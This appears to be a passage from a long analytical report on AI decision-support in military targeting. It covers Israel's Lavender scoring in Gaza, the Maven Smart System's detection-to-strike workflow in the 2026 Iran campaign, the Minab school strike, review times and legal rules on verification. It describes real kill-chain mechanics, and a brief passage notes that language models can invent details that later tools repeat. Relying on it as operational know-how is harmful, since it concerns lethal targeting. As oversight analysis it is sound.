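| Rule before the war, according to the Washington Post | Two pieces of human-derived intelligence supporting the prediction | Most listings that rest only on patterns in data | Cases in which both sources are wrong |
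| Rule at the start of the war, according to the Washington Post | One such piece | Some of the same errors | Cases in which the single source is wrong |
| Junior targets, according to +972 Magazine | Whether the person is male | Women listed by mistake | Every man listed by mistake |

Suppose hypothetically that an independent source would wrongly support a mistaken listing 20% of the time. Of 3,700 mistaken listings, about 150 would pass a check requiring two such sources, 740 would pass a check requiring one, and all 3,700 would pass with no corroboration. Halving the required evidence can therefore let through several times as many errors, although stricter checks would also reject some real militants.

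The male-only check was poorly suited to catching the errors that B. considered most common. He said most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. An officer listening to the voice would catch the mistake if the phone had gone to the militant's wife, but not if it had gone to his brother. Spending five hours on the same check would not have helped. In the formula from the worked example, the officer approved true and false listings of men at the same rate, so the review did not reduce the share of listed men who were wrongly listed.

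A former senior official told the Post that reports to higher-ranking commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. An analyst could open the information behind a prediction, but another former official doubted that even the person preparing the report always knew which it was. Internal audits had found that some Arabic-language tools misunderstood slang, and that one was less accurate than a human officer. A commander who knew about those audits could not have used them to judge a finding if the report didn't identify which tool, if any, had produced it.

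The estimate of civilian harm could be just as hard to check. A soldier told the Post about a plan to bomb some 50 buildings in northern Gaza. His unit estimated how many people remained in a district by counting the phones connected to a nearby tower, then divided that estimate by the district's normal population. If the result was 25% or less, the software showed a green light and the building went to a commander for a decision.

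Suppose 10,000 people normally live in a district and the tower detects 2,000 phones. The result is 20%, so the light is green. But if there is one child without a phone or adult with a dead battery for each phone detected, 4,000 people are still there and the true figure is 40%. One building could also be full while the block beside it is empty, and a district average would hardly show this. The commander could refuse the strike, but would need another source, such as a drone overhead or a phone call to the residents, to learn that the green light was wrong. The soldier said calling people would have been more accurate but much slower.

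Reviewers also need to learn afterwards which approvals were mistakes. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. According to TRT Haber's summary of this +972 investigation, when a strike killed someone the algorithm had flagged, the military recorded that person as a terrorist, and by August 2026 it had examined only about 150 cases out of tens of thousands of attacks. If so, a wrongly listed man who died would count in the records as a correct identification, and the officers who set the next threshold would see no reason to raise it.

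## Iran, 2026: the Maven Smart System and the pace of approval

By the time US forces used the Maven Smart System against Iran, it did far more than mark vehicles. A user could find an object, propose attacking it, choose a weapon and order the strike on one screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated this at a Palantir conference on 12 March 2026, twelve days into the war.

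The fullest public text of Stanley's talk is *Multi-Domain AI*, a transcript on Flecto, a website that summarises videos. Flecto tidied his words and added its own description of his screens, so the interface details are less certain than what he said. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the system using Palantir documents, public demonstrations and Manson's book.

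### One detection, from sensor to strike

Centcom's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The sources include drone video, radar, intercepted communications and documents. Computer-vision models search the imagery and mark whatever they recognise with a yellow box on the user's screen. The map also outlines friendly forces and protected places such as schools and hospitals in blue, but a protected place is outlined only if somebody has recorded it as protected.

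An analyst then reviews the label. CSIS writes that people remain responsible for validating the AI's labels, and that Maven makes this quick and straightforward. But an analyst can confirm that a yellow box contains a lorry without learning whose lorry it is or what it carries. At this stage the lorry is still a point of interest in Captain Hawkins's sense.

Stanley narrowed a list of potential targets to one car in a parking lot, according to Awesome Capital (2026), a blog that reposted a news report on the demonstration. He used "left click, right click, left click" to move a detection into what he called a targeting workflow. The detection then appeared on a board divided into columns, and he said each column involved a different kind of decision. Flecto gives the column names as "deliberate", "dynamic", "in execution" and "complete".

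The software then proposed ways to attack. Stanley said the system automatically identifies the best asset (unit or aircraft) for the job. According to Flecto, the user could adjust the criteria, including time to target, fuel and munitions. The top match was a Stryker, an armoured vehicle, with a time to target of 4 minutes 23 seconds. CSIS describes the same sequence, in which the user compares assets, selects one, orders the strike and watches the result through the sensors.

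All the options in these descriptions are ways of striking. Neither description mentions an option to wait and keep watching, and none of the ranking criteria they list measures the danger to civilians. Staff may estimate that danger elsewhere in the system or outside it, since preparing a strike normally includes this. But a commander who saw only this screen would be choosing how to attack a target that someone else had already proposed.

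The demonstration also doesn't show how Centcom set the system up for Iran. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's British defence business, told Rozouvan that the system can adapt to how far a military wants to automate targeting, within legal bounds. Another Palantir representative gave the example of the platform sending a message straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, so that the pilot only had to confirm the attack by releasing the missile. The Janes report doesn't connect that example with Iran, but the example shows that the number of human steps depends on the customer's choices as well as the software.

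### Where a point of interest becomes a nomination

Stanley's three clicks are most likely the point where the car goes from a software detection to what is effectively a target nomination. They put it on a board where the next stage is choosing a weapon.

The interface marks the change by moving the item from the map to the board. It is unclear whether it also shows users that they have made a formal proposal. Stanley said that after the clicks the item "magically" becomes "a detection in the workflow", so he called it a detection both before and after. Flecto's summary calls the step a "nomination", and Bivens's hostile commentary, *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death*, calls the item a "nominated target" at the next stage, but both terms came from people who watched the video.

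Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who directed Project Maven in its early years, described three separate steps in *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a Council on Foreign Relations panel held more than three months into the war. AI may help discover a target, a process must then nominate it, and finally a person, usually the three-star commander of the air, land or naval component, decides whether to strike it. He said all three steps can take less than ten minutes for dynamic targets.

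If Centcom follows that sequence, three clicks are not enough to get a car destroyed. But the demonstration left out most of the details that would show how separate the stages are in practice, such as who may make the clicks, whether a second person must agree, and what evidence the next person sees. The clicks would create a real barrier between finding and nominating if they opened a form that required two sources, but almost none if they only copied a label and coordinates into the next column. A viewer of the video might not be able to tell which they did.

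Outsiders may also misunderstand the word "targeting". A speaker quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) said that it sounds like shooting to the public, but is really a "very bureaucratic, large-scale doctrinal process". That is a fair reason not to equate the clicks with firing a weapon. It also means that the safeguards lie in the bureaucracy, so it matters which parts of it the software removes.

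In a rough count she gave Hendrix, Manson said the people building the Maven Smart System had identified six points in a decision cycle where a human was present. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one a person was becoming a supervisor. The commander still made the final decision to strike. Her figures come from reporting in 2023 and 2024, so they may have changed. The count doesn't show whether the three replaced steps were checks or clerical work.

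### What language models are reported to add

Computer vision produces Stanley's yellow boxes, but Maven also uses large language models, which interpret and write text. CSIS reports that Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, had been Maven's language model up to the time of the war. Palantir announced its partnership with Anthropic in November 2024. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on military use has since led the government to order Claude's removal, and other companies' models may take its place.

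Claims about what these models do rest on very different kinds of evidence. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, which reports usage figures the Pentagon released about the war, includes one of the few official descriptions of their role.

| Reported function of language models | Who reports it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about uploaded documents and helping users build their own tools | CSIS | Unpublished Palantir documentation |
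| Sifting intelligence reports and drafting summaries or possible courses of action | Breaking Defense | A Pentagon spokesperson, describing Maven without naming a model |
| Helping analysts interpret an enemy's intent, and finding patterns over time in thousands of detections | CSIS | Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief who left government in 2025 |
| Making targeting five times faster | CSIS | An anonymous official quoted in Manson's book |
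| Flagging potential targets for commanders in Iran | Lyngaas | Several unnamed people familiar with the operations |
| Generating target lists, ranking them by strategic importance and producing new lists after strikes | Arms Control Association | No source given for this claim |

The closer a claim comes to saying that Claude chose targets, the weaker its public sourcing is. The well-documented functions are those of a research assistant, while claims about the most consequential functions rely on unnamed people whose reliability readers can't assess. Those people may well be right, since those who know most about a classified system can rarely speak openly.

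Some of the accounts are also more compatible than they first seem. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that language models are speeding up the processes that allow a quick decision, not finding targets through computer vision. A language model could still flag a potential target without analyzing images. For example, if its summary of 400 intelligence reports named a warehouse that appeared in three of them, an analyst would have a new place to examine.

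That kind of flag is harder to check than a yellow box. An analyst can compare a box marked "vehicle" with the picture inside it, but has to open the original reports to find out whether a summary is accurate. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, said in Harding's *AI at war in Iran*, published on 11 March, that nobody can tell an accurate summary from an invented one by looking at it. He also warned that other AI tools could repeat and amplify a made-up detail from an early briefing. A commander might then see the same claim in three documents and take it for confirmation, much as readers of the President's briefs before the Iraq war thought there were more sources than there were.

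The usage figures suggest that the military relied heavily on the models. Breaking Defense reports that classified use of Maven rose by 89% from one month to the next during the campaign. Peak daily use of the language models, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), rose by 4,425%, to about 45 times its earlier level, and reached roughly 20 billion tokens in a day. Breaking Defense puts a heavy individual user at up to 250,000 tokens a day, so the peak equals the use of 80,000 such people. These figures measure all text going in and out, without separating target lists from supply requests, and the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from Iran.

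### The pace of the campaign

The first day had more than 1,000 targets, the highest daily figure made public. Harding reported 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days, and the White House reported more than 13,000 targets over 38 days. Pigman (2026), in *AI at war*, a report for the news agency AFP, cites a CSIS estimate that after three weeks the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day.

Manson also said Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models, and 5,000 with them, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). The last column of this table shows the average interval between targets if one person had approved them all without a break.

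| Period or capacity | Targets a day | Interval for a single approver |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 86 seconds or less |
| First 11 days | 500 | 2 minutes 53 seconds |
| After three weeks | 300 to 500 | 2 minutes 53 seconds to 4 minutes 48 seconds |
| All 38 days | 342 | 4 minutes 13 seconds |
| Reported capacity without language models | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| Reported capacity with language models | 5,000 | 17 seconds |

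US forces struck far fewer targets than the 5,000 a day implied by the 17-second figure. They struck about 1,000 on the first day and about 350 on an average day. The capacity figures may also come from a single source. CSIS cites an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency for the claim that language models brought a fivefold gain, and the increase from 1,000 to 5,000 presumably comes from that claim. Neither account explains whether "processing" a target includes a person's review of it.

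A capacity of 5,000 candidates a day would still matter if the system ever ran near it. With enough aircraft and missiles to strike 342 a day, commanders would never reach most of the list, and the ranking would act as a second filter, as in the worked example.

### Why the interval is not the review time

The 86 seconds has become a popular way to express the worry about speed. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who spoke on the same panel as Shanahan, put it at about 70 seconds per decision on the first day if approvals came rapidly one after another. But many people can review targets at the same time. The average time they have is:

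reviewers × minutes each spends reviewing ÷ number of targets to review

Suppose 20 people each spend eight hours a day on reviews, for a total of 9,600 minutes. They would have almost ten minutes for each of 1,000 targets, 28 minutes for each of 342, and just under two minutes for each of 5,000. If staff had vetted 800 of the first day's 1,000 targets before the war and spent no more time on them, the team would have 48 minutes for each of the other 200. The number of reviewers at Centcom and the share of targets that staff vetted in advance are not public, so the actual time per target could be far from any of these figures.

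Two things, however, reduce the time available for each proposal. Reviewers also spend time on proposals they reject, which aren't included in the count of strikes. If they rejected one proposal for every one they approved, the time for each would halve. A site that staff vetted long ago may also have changed, so someone has to check it again, which could take an hour or a few seconds.

The single-approver figure is more relevant to the commander at the end of the process. A three-star officer who personally approved 1,000 targets during a 16-hour day would have had less than a minute for each. Shanahan doesn't find short approvals surprising in themselves. He said such a commander relies on a team of professionals, and that their conversations about a target may be very brief. Especially sensitive targets may need approval from a four-star officer, the defense secretary or the White House.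 Targets already in the "standing target deck", a list prepared in advance, are probably approved very quickly. The length of an approval therefore doesn't show how much staff work came before it, which could be weeks or almost none.

Extra reviewers are less help with dynamic targets. If a missile launcher will leave in eight minutes, a hundred analysts can check several sources at once, but they still have only eight minutes and cannot wait to see where the launcher goes next. The number of dynamic targets in the campaign is unpublished. According to the Arms Control Association, the White House total includes more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 targets in the industrial base. Staff could have vetted most of the industrial targets beforehand because factories do not move, but air-defence launchers often do.

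The share of new targets probably grew as the war went on. Shanahan said that in every conflict, after about two weeks of working through the deliberate list, commanders start to hear demands to find more targets. Staff had less time to study these new targets before the decision, so reviews did not necessarily become easier when strikes fell from about 500 a day in the first 11 days to about 280 a day in the remaining 27.

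### The targeter who clicked "accept"

An account in GZERO Media's article sounds like direct evidence of rushed approval. The article retells Manson's story of an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first but came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea why Maven had flagged them.

The article gives no date or setting for the episode. Because it appeared on 11 May 2026, alongside figures about the current system, a reader could easily place the man in the Iran campaign. But his story closely matches that of the officer of the 18th Airborne Corps in Manson's Bloomberg report of February 2024, who used the same words about his work in an exercise. He is very probably the same person, in which case the clicking happened at least two years before the war, in a version of Maven that did not yet include Claude.

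His pace does help in interpreting the later numbers. At 45 seconds each, one officer could get through 640 targets in eight hours, so eight officers could get through 5,000 in a day. A force could therefore use the system's full reported capacity with a small team working at the speed he had already described as normal for him, without anyone having to decide in 17 seconds.

Not knowing why the machine flagged something is more troubling than the speed. In the experiments on machine advice, people seemed to resist bad advice better when they could compare it with evidence. An officer who knows the reason for a flag may see in 45 seconds that it is weak. Without the reason, another five minutes may not help much. It is also unclear what this officer was accepting. If he was confirming that a box contained a tank, and others would later decide whether to attack it, his speed was unremarkable.

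Israeli intelligence officers have told reporters how they approved targets in Gaza, but no comparable first-hand account by an American who approved targets in Iran seems to have been published. Noah Sylvia of RUSI told Harding that, based on American practice, he expected the US military to involve people for longer than the 20 seconds reported for Lavender. He also said that nobody outside knew how much automation the Trump administration would tolerate.

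### What forces do with the time saved

The strongest argument for Maven is that staff wasted most of their time before such tools existed. Colonel Cukor said in March 2026 that they had spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it, according to CSIS. Some staff collected printouts from terminals in different locations. Stanley said targeting staff had worked across eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand. Cukor's percentages are a founder's rough estimate, but few people defend the old way of working.

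His figures allow a simple calculation. Imagine a target that takes 100 minutes to prepare, 97 for gathering and three for analysis, and suppose that software cuts the gathering to a tenth. The whole job then takes 12.7 minutes. The force can use the gain in several ways:

| What the force does | Minutes of staff time per target | Minutes for analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 100 | 3 |
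| Prepares the same number of targets | 100 | about 90 |
| Prepares twice as many | 50 | about 40 |
| Prepares almost eight times as many | 12.7 | 3 |

A force could double its output and still examine each target about 13 times as long as before. It could also use the entire gain to process more targets, and the final approver would then see many more files, each checked no better than before. CSIS asserts that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". That is true of some rows in this table, but the software permits either use of the gain, so the outcome depends on what commanders ask for.

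Shanahan said he would love to see targeting staff and analysts get time back to review things, a hope he used to voice all the time. He is now unsure it will happen, because the pressure to "do more, do more, do more" has become so intense. Sylvia likewise said that the faster tempo puts commanders under greater pressure to create targets. Lyngaas reports General Kurilla as saying that, in the years since Afghanistan, more data created a need for more people to review potential targets. That is hard to reconcile with the exercises in which 20 people replaced 2,000, unless reviewers were among those the Army kept.

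Access to more sources can improve even a short review. With all the feeds on one map, an analyst who doubts a label on a satellite image can open the radar or drone video for the same spot within seconds, which was hardly practical when the sources were in separate systems. If the reviewer does open the second source, it provides something close to the independent evidence that was so valuable in the worked example.

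Some of the benefits are unrelated to choosing targets. According to the Washington Institute, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with cutting the time for threat intelligence to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. That clearly makes a crew flying towards an Iranian missile battery safer, and a false warning usually does far less harm than a mistaken strike.

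According to Breaking Defense, Stanley told a conference after the campaign that humans and machines both make mistakes when working alone, and that he wants them to work as a team, with people supplying context and legal judgement. Shanahan agrees that both kinds of error matter. He recalls thinking in Maven's early days that people sometimes held the software to a higher standard than they held human analysts. He wants a comparison of people alone, machines alone and the two together, and says he would like more evidence that the combination works best.

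### The missing rejection rates and audits

Neither a rejection rate for the targets Maven helped produce in Iran nor an audit of its performance there appears to be public. Feldstein said he did not know the error rate and that the information either was classified or did not exist. Pigman reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to AFP on Maven's performance. Stanley has said that his office tests its algorithms diligently, but judging whether those tests predicted what happened would require published results from the campaign.

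The records for an audit may already exist. Manson told Hendrix that people had told her systems of this kind could improve accountability, because they tag every piece of data and investigators can trace it. If Maven also logs what reviewers do, it could show how long a file stayed open, which sources the reviewer looked at and who made the three clicks. The old mixture of whiteboards, slides and printouts could not have supplied those details. Manson added that judging the effect of speed would require the military to disclose how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to vet each target.

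A rejection rate would be hard to interpret by itself. If approvers rejected 2% of nominations, the staff below them might have already removed nearly every bad one, or the approvers might have been accepting nominations without checking them. An audit could separate these explanations by planting known errors in an exercise and counting how many the approvers caught. If 50 of 1,000 nominations were wrong and the approvers rejected 20, the rejection rate would be 2% whether all 20 were wrong or all 20 were valid.

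## The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran campaign, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city of 80,000 people in southern Iran. The school had 403 pupils, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026). *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that it stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The school had once been part of that base, according to an Associated Press assessment in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Some pupils were the children of Guard officers who worked at the base, and others came from local families.

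Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Other munitions hit the base. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes satellite images showing signs of at least seven explosions along a line about 325 metres long. President Trump at first blamed Iran, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out in March that neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks.

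In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission ruled out a stray missile and damage from the attack on the base. If the mission is right, people were mistaken about what the building was.

### How many people died

Most of the published death tolls come from Iranian officials, and the US government has not confirmed any of them. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said in early March that 150 students had died (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, Reuters). Iranian state media put the total at 168, most of them children. The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*, a digest of American reporting from March, gives a toll of at least 175.

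The Minab prosecutor later gave a lower total of 156, according to Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab*, although the same article also uses 168. ABC Color lists 120 pupils, 26 members of staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic, which adds up to 156. The UN mission counted at least 178 civilian deaths in Minab and in a separate strike on Lamerd. It attributed 22 of them to Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab. The mission may have relied on the prosecutor's count, so the match is not independent confirmation. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

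Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quoted Banafsheh Zand, an Iranian-American journalist who doubted the early figures. She said they came only from the regime and asked what 65 boys would have been doing in a girls' school. Her second objection probably rests on an early misdescription of the school, since the later breakdown lists 73 boys and 47 girls, but her first is harder to dismiss.

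### What investigators have concluded

Within days, US military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. On 11 March, several news organisations reported a preliminary finding that Central Command had made a targeting mistake using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies intelligence to the armed forces. Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command. In May, Admiral Cooper linked the impact to an American attack in testimony to the House of Representatives, ABC Color reports. The administration has still not publicly accepted responsibility, and in July Trump said he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

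Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold it until at least after the elections but had not made a final decision. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. On 27 November, after the elections, ABC Color reported that the Pentagon still had not released its conclusions.

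Most of what outsiders know about the inquiry therefore comes from anonymous officials who said they could share only limited information. Their direct involvement makes them better placed than most sources on this war, but outsiders cannot check their account against the evidence.

In its published report, the UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime, according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. The mission also said the failure to update the targeting databases and verify the building "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said it gave the report no credibility. The mission worked from interviews, imagery, video and expert advice, which are stronger evidence of what was visible at the school than of what American officers knew about it.

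### An old entry and newer evidence

American intelligence had identified the site as a military compound years earlier, when it still was one. Evidence that the site had changed built up over about a decade, in sources that did not feed into the main targeting database.

| When | Sign that the site had changed | Where the information was |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2016 | A new wall between the school and the base | Satellite images |
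| By 2017 | Finished walls and separate entrances | Commercial satellite images |
| 2018 | Brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings | Commercial satellite images |
| 2019 | An American analyst's remarks about the changes | An intelligence system with no connection to the main database |
| Before the strike | A school website, labels on online maps and a business listing | The public internet |

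The dates for the wall come from Amnesty International's analysis, which Livingstone cites. The next three rows come from the Los Angeles Times. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that analysts reviewed the building again in later years but that nobody corrected the main database.

The analyst's remarks in the table show that a person had looked at the site and noted that it had changed seven years before the strike. However, the change was recorded only where the people preparing targets would not see it. In Belgrade in 1999, by contrast, the databases did not record the Chinese embassy's move at all.

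Centcom staff then entered the site into Maven with other potential targets. It was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. It is unclear whether the school was ever on a no-strike list. If nobody had recorded it as protected, Maven's map would have shown no warning there.

The Pentagon teams that work to reduce civilian harm did not review the Minab site, officials told Bloomberg, partly because the teams had been cut and partly because commanders had chosen not to involve them in planning. The Pentagon built up these teams after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. They map the civilian surroundings of a proposed target, estimate who is likely to be present and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Hegseth cut the teams by about 90%, and Centcom's went from ten people to one. Their reviews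 had become routine but were not mandatory. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the school, although a team that mapped the area with recent images or an online map would have had a good chance of noticing it.

### Human error or reliance on Maven?

Two accounts of AI's part in the strike appeared six months apart. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in Semafor that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed the analysts who build target lists. These sources said the base would have been a deliberate target, from a list that the United States had compiled over decades and military lawyers had examined. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed an anomaly, they would normally have asked for computer-vision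 software to compare old and new images of the site. It is unclear whether anyone requested that comparison.

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because software can process far more images and documents than people can, and that even an internet search could have prevented the strike. His account explains well how the wrong entry got into the database. But much of it describes how such targets normally move through the system, with phrases like "would have been" and "likely", and it was published soon after the formal investigation began. He also says that Maven can suggest targets and help rank ways of attacking them, so his headline is firmer than his evidence about this target.

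The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September agreed that the intelligence was out of date, but added that some Centcom personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven. These personnel expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about a target, though the officials did not know why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but that users often come to expect more of a tool than the contract promises.

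The two accounts conflict less than they appear to in the headlines, because relying on software for a check it does not perform is also a human error. Such errors of omission are the form of automation bias that the West Point experiment could not measure.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 entries in a target database are out of date. If the software does not check for outdated entries, it will give no warnings, and 2% of the entries will be wrong. The lack of a warning then gives a reviewer no added reason to trust an entry. If the software did check, and caught 15 of the 20 with no false alarms, only about 0.5% of the entries without a warning would be wrong. The reviewer would then have some reason to trust those entries, but any one of them could look the same on the screen in both cases.

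In March, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked Hegseth how far US forces had used AI in the Iran strikes. It is still unclear whether Maven ranked the school highly. The Los Angeles Times reported that the site "ultimately emerged" as a recommended target, which could mean that the software ranked it, planners chose it, or some of both. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* cites Washington Post reporting that US forces used Maven to generate and prioritise targets in the campaign, but notes that this does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

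Planners might well have chosen the site without Maven. The Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list of priorities, so an entry describing one of its facilities would have attracted attention in a spreadsheet too. Maven may have mattered more by increasing the number of targets. Officials said it cut hours of work on target lists to several minutes, which presumably made it easier to prepare so many for the first day. With slower tools, Centcom might have struck fewer places and left this one for later, or it might still have included this one because of its priority. Judging which is more likely would require the ranking, the planners' instructions, and the list before and after Maven processed it.

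The public also does not know who gave the final approval, how long that person spent reviewing the site, or whether the file included a recent photograph. In March, investigators did not fully understand how the DIA's old data had reached Centcom or why nobody had rechecked it. Any answer they have found since would be in the unpublished report.

### What better checks could have caught

The strike exposes a weakness in final approval even if AI played no part in it. As in Belgrade, reviewers who all relied on the same faulty record could each work competently and still pass on the mistake. If the record lists a building as belonging to the Revolutionary Guard, a lawyer may give correct advice about attacking a Guard building, and a commander who asks whether the lawyer cleared the target will truthfully be told yes.

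Time pressure explains only part of this failure. Officials said the demand for an overwhelming first day left less time to finalise targets. But the school had been in the same place for about ten years, and analysts could have corrected its entry at any point in that time. The rush mainly removed the last chance to catch an existing error.

Even a last check of the targets need not have taken long. If looking at a recent satellite image and searching an online map took five minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours, or roughly a day's work for ten people. This would miss some civilian buildings, because many have no website or sign, but it would probably have found the Minab school, which had murals on its outside walls and a website with a lot of information about its pupils and teachers.

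The strongest part of Albergotti's argument is that software could do much of the same work. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies or facts that would disqualify it, according to a person familiar with the matter, who said the functions had already caught some anomalies. This claim deserves caution because it is anonymous praise for a product, and an anomaly may be as minor as a wrong date. Still, it suggests that an automatic check was feasible and that Minab may not have been the only faulty entry.

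A check of this kind would need to consider the new wall together with the playground, the separate entrance and the name on the map. Bases add walls and buildings all the time, so software that flagged every change would give reviewers too many false alarms. The check would also need access to the system in which the analyst had recorded the changes in 2019, which might have helped more than a better image-recognition model. Somebody would then have to resolve the warning before the target could go forward, because the analyst's accurate remarks had not stopped anything.

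## Laws and rules: what they require of human approval

The laws of war oblige attackers to check what they are attacking. The fullest wording is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and has no special protection. They must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The duty to verify falls on planners as well as whoever gives final approval, so the staff who prepare a target file can't leave all the checking to the commander.

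The treaty does not bind the main parties to these wars. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. But in a 2005 study, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) listed the duty to verify as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The United States has disputed the study's methods. Its own law-of-war manual still requires feasible precautions, and since a 2023 revision it has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

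"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. The law therefore sets no minimum time or number of sources for checking a target. A crew facing an incoming missile may be required to check less than staff who have had a factory on file for ten years. The law also places no explicit limits on where armed forces may use AI in preparing a strike, as Lyngaas reported.

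### When software has chosen the information

Courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of devastating northern Norway without military need, because he had honestly but wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue his own. Without such a rule, commanders could be convicted for honest mistakes.

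The rule can also leave nobody criminally responsible when an error passes from one person or agency to the next. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and advised against an investigation. It reasoned that the aircrew had received the wrong target and that another agency had misinformed the senior leaders. A state can break the law in such a case even if no individual has committed a crime.

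Software makes this problem harder. Suppose ten reports mention a warehouse, and a tool shows the commander the three it ranks highest. One of the other seven describes a clinic. An attack may be reasonable based on the three reports alone, and the more a tool leaves out, the easier it is for a commander to act reasonably on what remains. The legal question then has to include whether relying on the tool was reasonable, and whether the people who chose and tested it knew what it tended to miss. The Yugoslavia committee gave some support for asking this wider question when it wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating information about targets.

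The same software can make the duty stricter. A force might not have been able to compare recent photographs of 1,000 sites by hand before a campaign, but if it owns a tool that can do this overnight, it will struggle to argue that it could not have checked. After the Minab school strike, Palantir reportedly added functions that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. If they work, future strikes based on outdated records will be harder to defend.

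### Directive 3000.09 and the tools it leaves out

The main American rule on AI and weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Leaving it open is defensible, because the right amount of judgement differs between a missile-defence battery and a planned strike on a building. But the vagueness makes it very difficult to show that any particular approval fell short. Another difficulty is that the requirement concerns design, and a system can allow careful judgement that nobody has time to exercise.

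Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the West Point study, led the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office when the department revised the directive in 2023. He told reporters that it sets requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but does not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

Whether the directive covers decision-support tools depends on what counts as part of a weapon. It addresses autonomous and semi-autonomous functions "in weapon systems", and its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes "cueing potential targets to operators", so it covers flagging software built into an armed drone. Its coverage of software used at headquarters is less clear. The Maven Smart System can pass an order to a unit that fires, which gives some basis for treating Maven and the unit's weapons as one system, but a program that only sorts satellite images would almost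 certainly fall outside the directive.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, and that the Pentagon should change its definition to match. This change would close much of the gap, but it might also impose weapon-style reviews on software used mainly to find photographs, unless the new definition distinguished that software from software that selects targets.

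Softer guidelines do cover these tools. A 2021 Pentagon memo lists six tenets for responsible AI, which stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, pointed out that the document is a memo and not a department instruction.

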